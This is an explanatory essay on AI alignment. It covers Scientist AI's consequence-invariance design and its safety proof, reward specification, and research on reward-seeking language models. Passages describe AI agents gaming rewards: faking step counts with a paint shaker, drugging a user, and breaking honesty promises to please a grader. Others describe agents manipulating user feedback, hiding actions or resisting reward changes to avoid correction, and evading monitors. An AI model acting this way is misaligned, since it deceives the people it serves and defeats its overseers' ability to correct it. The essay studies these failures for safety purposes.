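Scoring the forecaster on past concerts prevents its forecasts from affecting ticket sales, because those sales are over. Keeping each forecast secret until after the concert does the same. In both cases the score still depends on the forecast's accuracy, but the forecast can't affect the score by changing ticket sales.

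The same method distinguishes signals that an agent affects from signals it has a reason to affect. The cleaning robot may warm the room by driving fast, which gives an arrow from its actions to temperature. If no path leads from temperature to the reward, the robot has no reason to change the temperature. Under a bump ceiling, a path leads from the robot's actions through the bump sensor to the penalty, so it may gain by unplugging the sensor.

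Such a diagram can show that an incentive is present, but Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that the training method determines whether a system acts on it. A predictor that treats outcomes as given when it learns does not exploit the path through ticket sales. The designer should therefore also draw a diagram for each selection step, with the choice of version as the decision. For the company that compares two forecasters on live concerts, this diagram would show a path through ticket sales to the score that decides which version is kept. A diagram can also omit an arrow that nobody thought of.

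### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping prediction separate from goals in a much more powerful system. This system, called Scientist AI, would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It could help human scientists, or serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

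One proposal for preventing hidden goals is to fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world, and to ask the system some questions about imagined settings in which it does not exist or affects nothing. Its proponents expect more computing power to make the system safer, because the objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the predictor closer to it.

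The later papers come largely from LawZero, which is building the system. Fornasiere and colleagues say its central training rule, consequence invariance, removes any training signal about the effects of the system's predictions. If the training signal does not depend on whether an answer led to good or bad events, the predictor cannot learn from it to bring about the good ones.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a more formal design. The predictor takes a natural-language statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed set of data. The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question.

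People write text in pursuit of their own goals, so a system that learns to continue text may learn to imitate those goals. The design therefore rewrites most text as a record of who said what, which makes an expressed goal evidence about the person who wrote it. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it does not. The predictor also has to estimate the probability that each recorded claim is true.

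The rule of consequence invariance forbids training to reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. The rule also applies to choosing between saved versions of the predictor, so it excludes the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers may also add effects they later observe to the data for a new training run, as ordinary records.

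A mathematical version resembles the test of reversing a signal's sign. Training must proceed the same way, apart from the labels, under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. A training process that rewarded the predictor for causing heads would fail, because after the swap it would be rewarding tails.

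Bengio and colleagues illustrate the protection this gives with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that published forecasts can affect. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down cannot steer the number towards 5 from both above and below, because it would also have to steer it towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has.

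### What the 2026 proof assumes

Even with an honest target, training might by chance produce an imperfect predictor that is dangerous. The proof concerns a predictor with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds it if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it with this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit under the ideal posterior.

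The theorem states that, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. After training, the share in each band is at most $C\times R$, and so is the average over all bands. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

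The proof is short because most of the argument is in the assumptions. Consequence invariance supports the assumption that $C$ is small, although it does not appear in the inequality. Training without any signal about consequences does not directly favour dangerous predictors, but they could still become more common by accident if they shared some feature that training does favour.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them, which makes 10,000 errors. If one per cent of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

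Independence matters here because predictions that share weights tend to share mistakes. If a single misconception, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be one per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors vary widely with little effect on their loss. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not establish the claim by finding none.

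The guardrail also has to be adequate over a whole deployment. Many answers that each raise the risk slightly could together raise it a lot, even if every probability were correct. Bengio and colleagues assume that the ideal posterior with its guardrail stays within the limit, and they note that developers would have to check this for each use. If this assumption holds, then with enough computing power the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This result is simpler and needs no assumption about $C$ or $R$.

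The proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people who use accurate predictions to do harm. It also leaves out hostile inputs, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors. The posterior may not reflect a danger that the data do not reveal, and someone could manipulate it by choosing the data or the prior. The design is also incomplete, since the paper states what the rewriting of text must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

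### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that minimising prediction error does not give a system a goal, or a reason to make the world more predictable or protect itself, because training never rewards the predictor for changing what it predicts. This is the difference between the concert forecaster that settles at 0.5 and the one that moves to 0 or 1. The argument is convincing about the training signal, but less convincing about a long series of training runs. If developers compare successive predictors in use and keep the design that performs best, their decisions become an outer loop, and the rule would have to cover those decisions too.

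Training might also produce a predictor with an internal goal that its loss never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer with the argument from rarity, which depends on $C$ and $R$. They add that the system has to express its reasoning in explicit statements and the predictor also estimates the probabilities of those statements, which should make a hidden plan harder to maintain. They accept that the predictor could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

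*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that honest answers could lead to dangerous actions. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. A guardrail could withhold that answer if it detected the danger. The plan could do harm even if the predictor had no goal of its own, so separating prediction from maximisation cannot replace control over how people use the answers.

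The post also argues that to learn what causes what, a system must either act or add causal assumptions to what it observes, so a system that never experiments would fall behind one that does. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before their effects. The 2026 design's data can also include results from other people's experiments. A predictor can learn from a clinical trial without running it, much as an off-policy learner can use another robot's experience. It would still depend on others to run the most informative experiments.

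Podcast host Robert Wiblin, in his introduction to an interview with Bengio, mentions critics who doubt that the method would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late because other AI systems are advancing so quickly. Wiblin also reports that Bengio has extended the design to turn the predictor into a capable agent, and that Bengio believes this agent can keep the safety guarantees. The 2026 proof covers only the predictor, so such an agent would need its own safety argument.

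### A checklist for auditing a design

1. List everything that changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, including exploration bonuses, penalties and ceilings. Any prediction, prediction error or weight change on the list is part of the goal.
2. Reverse the sign of each predicted signal and retrain, then do the same after multiplying the signal by ten. If behaviour changes consistently over several runs, find out how the signal affects it. Shared features can explain some changes.
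3. Trace what each forecast can affect, including people, controllers, sensors and future training data. Look for a path from there back to a score.
4. List every choice between versions of the system, including automatic tuning, live tests and the decision about which version to release. Base these choices on recorded outcomes that the versions could not have affected.
5. Check the calibration of published forecasts as well as their accuracy. If accuracy improves while calibration gets worse, the forecasts may be changing the outcomes.
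6. If training has an outer loop, train some systems without it. Compare how much each kind changes its users or surroundings at the same level of accuracy.
7. If more than one forecast would come true once published, fix the rule for choosing between them in advance and keep it outside the predictor.
8. Repeat the audit whenever the training method changes, even if the reward and the loss stay the same.

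## What the separation does for specifying an agent's goals

A designer who separates predictions from goals still has to decide which signals the agent should maximise. The cleaning robot can predict dust, bumps and noise without trying to change any of them, and its owner can combine the predictions into a goal later. But the owner has to find a combination that, when maximised, leaves the house clean and undamaged, and training has to produce a robot that pursues that goal.

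### Building a reward from measurable signals

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) points out that an agent could measure many quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy use and hours of sleep. Each could be a cumulant to predict or a reward to maximise. The paper suggests that a system could learn how to combine them into a reward.

Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it measures what happened after the agent acted. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of answers that nobody has tried out. Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained this way can't discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. A grounded reward for a cake recipe would instead come from the people who ate the cake.

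An agent that maximised one fixed signal would be hard to direct towards whatever its user wanted. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. The network might calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or from exam results if they ask for help with Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

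The result is two levels of optimisation. With $\eta$ for the parameters of the reward network and $F$ for the user's feedback, one way to write them is

$$\pi_\eta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R^{\,\eta}_{t+k+1}\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[F]$$

At the lower level, the agent learns the policy that maximises the current reward. The upper level changes the reward so that the resulting policy gets better feedback. It resembles the outer loop of Veeriah and colleagues' question network, except that it chooses signals for the agent to maximise rather than predict.

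Suppose a fitness assistant's daily reward is the user's steps, in thousands, plus $w$ times their hours of sleep. It can persuade the user to run late at night, which gives 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, or to walk in the morning, which gives 9,000 steps and 8 hours. With $w=1$, running scores 19 and walking scores 17, so the assistant learns to recommend running. The tired user gives negative feedback, and the upper level responds by raising $w$ to 2, without the user having to state what an hour of sleep is worth. Walking now scores 25 and running 24, so the assistant learns to recommend walking.

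### Gaming the signals

Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan would fail with a powerful agent. One reason is specification gaming, where an agent scores well on the stated reward in a way the designer did not want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course.

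The fitness assistant could game its reward too. Byrnes points out that if the step count comes from a wearable tracker, the assistant could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose the shaker registers 60,000 steps a day and the user sleeps for 8 hours. This scores 68 with $w=1$ and 76 with $w=2$. It beats both running and walking whenever the weight on steps is positive and the weight on sleep isn't negative. Removing steps from the reward would leave only sleep, which the assistant could increase by drugging the user.

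Byrnes therefore doubts that the upper level would help. He calls the space of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every reward function the upper level can choose leads a capable agent to do something harmful, choosing more cleverly makes no difference.

The agent can influence the user's feedback as well. Silver and Sutton note that one could view grounded feedback as the agent's overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then earn more reward by forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback. Training the agent only on the lower-level reward would not necessarily remove this incentive. If the agent's return includes rewards that arrive after the next adjustment, it can gain by steering the user's feedback towards weights that are easy to satisfy.

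In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver gave a partial answer using the example of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and covers the world in them. Silver argues that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress once it made too many paperclips, and would change the combination of signals it was optimising. Silver does not claim a full solution and expects the problem to need an enormous amount of research. Silver and Sutton likewise write that trial and error can often correct a bad reward function, but that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

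The disagreement is largely about whether the correction would come in time. Byrnes agrees that developers can train an agent, see what it does and change the reward if they dislike the result. He expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experiments take may slow AI progress, which would leave more time for corrections. But this would not slow every kind of gaming, because moving a step tracker takes minutes rather than the years needed for a drug trial.

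A commenter on Byrnes's post was more hopeful, arguing that developers might have to solve specification gaming before they could build anything very powerful, because an AI rewarded for research papers that only looked good would not make real discoveries. Byrnes replied that developers could avoid having to solve it first by using a simple reward button, which a person would press only after confirming that a project had worked, for example once the profit was in the bank. Such a reward could train a very profitable agent if the agent could learn from rewards that rare. It would not be good enough for AI safety research, where people can be convinced by wrong arguments, and it would fail once the agent could seize the button.

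Byrnes's examples make a strong case against rewards built from a few sensors, at least for an agent that can control those sensors. The examples don't rule out every reward function, and Byrnes thinks a good one probably exists. Something in the human brain's reward system makes most people care about others, though nobody knows how it works. Byrnes also limits the argument to agents that learn nearly all their behaviour through reinforcement learning. Language models first learn to continue human text, so Byrnes takes their friendly behaviour as some evidence that they aren't just pretending.

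An agent might learn the wrong goal even from a reward that no agent could game. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation pursues something other than what it was rewarded for in training. Byrnes traces this to the learned value function. An agent that plans ahead compares its plans using predicted values, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. TD learning makes the predictions match the reward in familiar situations, but they can be wrong for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. The reward will correct the prediction afterwards, which is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

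Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned values count against taking it, even though it would produce a large reward in the brain. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes alcohol or opioids less rewarding, in effect editing their own reward function. This is sensible for a person, but an AI that did the same could end up with goals its designer never chose.

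### Can one number express a goal?

Silver and Sutton's network combines many signals but still outputs one number. The reward hypothesis holds that one number is enough to express any goal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton make the different claim that maximising a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce intelligence, since even a simple goal may require many skills. That claim could be true even if some goals were impossible to express as a reward. An agent could also become very capable while maximising the wrong reward.

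Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis holds. They start from someone's preferences between possible histories of the agent, including gambles between histories. An expected sum of discounted rewards can represent those preferences exactly when they meet five conditions. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility:

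- The person can compare any two options.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- If they prefer A to B, they still do so after mixing each with the same chance of C.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition concerns time. If $u$ measures how good a history is and $t\cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by future $A$, it amounts to

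$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big]$$

Adding the same step to the start of two futures can shrink the difference in value between them, by a discount that may depend on the step, but it can't reverse which one is better.

The owner's limit on bumps breaks the third condition. If the owner wants as much dust as possible with an expected bump return of at most 2, "always slow" is better than "always fast", which brings 5 bumps. The third condition then implies that "always slow" is also better than a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of "always fast" and a 60 per cent chance of "always slow". But the owner prefers the gamble, because it brings an expected 14 dust instead of 10 and its expected 2 bumps are within the limit. An expected return can't reproduce this preference, because the gamble's value is a weighted average of the values of its two parts and can't exceed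 both.

An owner's preferences break the condition about time if the owner will forgive one bump but not two. If the robot hasn't bumped into anything yet, the owner may prefer a future in which it collects plenty of dust but bumps once to a slow, bump-free one. If the robot has just hit the sofa, the owner prefers the bump-free future. The designer can fix this by adding the number of bumps so far to the state and penalising only bumps after the first.

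Some goals need this kind of memory even though they sound simple. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that there are tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. Suppose the owner wants the robot to drive at the same speed in the hall and the kitchen, whether slow or fast. If such a reward makes "slow in both" and "fast in both" optimal from every starting point, then either speed is optimal in either room, so "slow in the hall, fast in the kitchen" is also optimal, which the owner doesn't want. A reward can express this goal if the state also includes the robot's previous speed.

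These results make the reward hypothesis more plausible for many practical goals, but they only establish whether a suitable reward exists. The designer still has to find and measure it. For example, the goal "the furniture is undamaged" may satisfy all five conditions, but the robot has no sensor for damage.

### Is a vector of rewards better?

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues that agents should receive a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. This would let an agent adapt when people's priorities change and handle trade-offs that a weighted sum can't express. Vamplew and colleagues also consider this safer, because maximising a single number without limit can do great damage to anything the number leaves out.

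The agent still has to choose one action, but it can rule some out without turning the vector of returns into a single ranking. If bumps are bad, driving slowly gives the robot returns of 10 for dust and 0 for bumps, driving fast gives 20 and −5, and ramming gives 0 and −10. The robot can rule out ramming, which is worse than driving slowly on both counts, but the returns alone don't determine whether driving slowly or driving fast is better.

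The objection is correct if the weights are fixed. A robot that always maximises dust minus bumps is an ordinary reward maximiser, whether it receives two numbers or their difference. The vector matters if the weights might change, because a robot that keeps dust and bumps separate can recalculate its values when the owner raises the bump penalty, as with successor features. A robot that recorded only the totals has to relearn its values.

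Some goals, such as the limit on expected bumps, also don't reduce to a fixed weighted sum. If the owner instead cared about the total number of bumps in each separate run, a single reward could express that. The designer would give the reward at the end of the run and include the totals so far in the state. Learning might be slower because the reward would arrive late.

Vamplew and colleagues' case for flexibility is stronger than their case for safety. A separate safety objective can stop a designer from forgetting about bumps, but it still depends on a bump sensor. If an agent gains by unplugging that sensor when bumps are one term in a weighted sum, it may also gain by unplugging it when bumps are subject to a limit. And although a vector can make a trade-off visible, the designer still has to think of each objective to include it.

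### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Suppose the designer removes "ram" from the cleaning robot's actions. A robot trained to maximise dust now drives fast because that gives a dust return of 20 instead of 10. A robot trained to maximise bumps also drives fast because that gives a bump return of 5 instead of 0. They behave identically, so nobody could tell from watching them which reward each was trained on.

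Reversing the sign of each signal and retraining would reveal the training reward, but not what the trained robot would do in a new situation. Driving fast brings more dust, more bumps and more motor noise. A neural network trained with dust as its only reward could have learned to favour whatever made the motor louder, since this earned just as much reward. If someone later fitted a quiet motor, a robot with this network might start ramming the furniture.

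Alex Turner, who also proposed the penalty for side effects, made the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, but this doesn't mean the agent represents the reward or tries to get more of it. If a robot never happens to pour dust in front of its own sensor, training never reinforces that trick, however much reward it would earn.

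This is compatible with the definition of wanting used so far, which concerns the direction in which training shifts an agent's actions. The dust robot wants dust in that sense. Turner's point is about what the robot pursues after training, which may be dust, noise or a collection of habits with no single aim. A later post, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, makes the narrower claim that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise its reward function. Its title adds the qualification that researchers who want more capable systems do try to increase reward. If they keep the versions that score best, they add some of the pressure towards reward that a single training run might lack.

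Turner's point applies less to a robot that always picks the action with the highest predicted dust return, because such a robot pursues its own forecast of the reward. That forecast may still be wrong in new situations. In the comments on the 2025 post, Byrnes describes an agent that is rewarded whenever someone presses a button. Byrnes expects the agent to want the button pressed, but not necessarily to want to short-circuit the wire behind it. If it ever did short-circuit the wire, its predictions would change and it would probably want to do it again.

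Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks, then tested what they pursued in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive generalisation. If this holds for the robot, a loud motor could influence what it pursues more than a faint dust reading does, even though only dust was rewarded. A designer could make the intended signal the easiest one to notice during training.

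### Reward-seeking in language models

Language models can learn a lot about how developers train them, including that a program called a grader scores their answers. A model can therefore aim for a high score from the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming.

| | Reasons about what earns reward | Does not |
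|---|---|---|
| Earns reward in an unintended way | fakes passing a test because it expects this to score well | the boat that spins in circles |
| Behaves as intended | solves the problem honestly because it expects the grader to catch cheating | simply solves the problem |

Both entries in the bottom row look the same from outside. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and that another authority, such as the users or the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the preferences. Both copies then did the same task. The more their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference,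 the more the model counted as reward-seeking.

The method resembles reversing the sign of a signal, but reverses the model's belief about the reward instead of the reward. This shows what the trained model responds to, whereas retraining with a reversed reward shows what training favours. Højmark and colleagues could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might have recognised this as a test. They also couldn't rely on the model's written reasoning, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

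They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and then had to break the promise to finish the job.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
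|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the individual rates. Both sets of documents discussed honesty, which probably made the models more honest overall. At the early stage, both rates were well below the rate before the extra training. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

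Coding tasks gave similar results, but they varied more between evaluations. The documents were about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its responses changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to any document. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

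This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about reward, contrary to the strongest reading of Turner's argument. But it doesn't show whether the model values reward for its own sake. A model that pleased its grader to protect some other goal, such as avoiding further changes to itself, would produce the same test result.

The effect may also depend on the model and its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker? No* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the test to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. One small project can't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

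Researchers are trying to explain why some training runs produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from four organisations, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on different training pipelines and models.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simplified mathematical model to explore one possible pressure towards reward-seeking, the variety of the training tasks. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose the same number of training updates is spread over 100 types of task instead of one. A trick that works on only one type then gets about a hundredth of the practice, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. In the mathematical model, enough variety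 could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very unlikely at first. This matters for Silver and Sutton's proposal because an agent serving many users with different reward functions would get very varied training. It might learn to help each user, or to work out what the current reward function measures and pursue that. The two would look alike as long as the reward function matched what the user wanted.

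Training might also favour goals other than reward in this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that lead to behaviour training selects. For example, a model that wanted developers to keep and copy it might earn as much reward as one that wanted reward. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that such motivations will arise. If they do, a test for reward-seeking could miss a model that wanted to be copied, in cases where the behaviour that gets it copied differs from the behaviour that earns reward.

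Adding training examples may not fix a reward-seeker. If an agent learned to chase noise instead of dust, its designer could add rooms where loud driving collects little dust. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader wants will do well in every new example, so training has nothing to correct. Good results on safety tests are also weaker evidence that such a model is safe, because it may behave well only when it expects someone to grade it.

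### Fewer rewarded signals and more predicted ones

Keeping prediction separate from the goal lets the designer catch some of these failures. Suppose the fitness assistant is rewarded for steps and sleep, and only predicts heart rate. If it attaches the tracker to a paint shaker, the step count rises to 60,000 while the user's heart rate stays near its resting level. The assistant gains nothing by faking the heart rate, so the mismatch is good evidence that something is wrong. If heart rate were also part of the reward, the assistant could gain by faking both. A designer should therefore reward as few signals as the task allows and keep some relevant ones out of the reward as checks.

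The check becomes less reliable once it affects training. If the developers discard every assistant with a suspicious heart-rate record, they select for assistants whose records look normal, which could include one that fakes them. A monitor that interrupts the assistant can have the same effect if interruptions reduce its reward. Using a failed check to find and fix the fault in the reward is safer than retraining until the check passes.

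Predictions can also reveal a problem before the agent acts. An assistant that compares plans by their predicted steps, sleep and heart rate would forecast 60,000 steps at a resting heart rate for the shaker plan, and a person could reject the plan. This check covers only the signals that somebody chose to predict. If the assistant doesn't predict how the user will feel about losing the tracker, its forecasts won't include that harm. The forecasts may also be wrong for unfamiliar plans, which are often the ones that most need checking. Separate forecasts make such errors easier to find, since a designer can compare each one with what happened.

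Separate predictions make it easy to change the goal, but they don't guarantee the agent will accept the change. With a penalty of 1 per bump, the cleaning robot's best return is 15. If the owner raises the penalty to 3, it falls to 10. If the robot's training counts rewards from after the change, preventing the change could increase its return by up to 5. A robot with three actions can't prevent it, but a more capable agent might. The designer therefore also has to control who can change the weights, and make sure training doesn't reward the agent for influencing them.

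The separation is least useful when the agent doesn't use the predictions to choose its actions. A language model could accurately forecast dust, bumps or a user's heart rate while choosing its answers by what it thinks the grader wants. A designer could then learn little about the model's goal from its forecasts, and would have to test it in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions, as Højmark and colleagues did with the promise.
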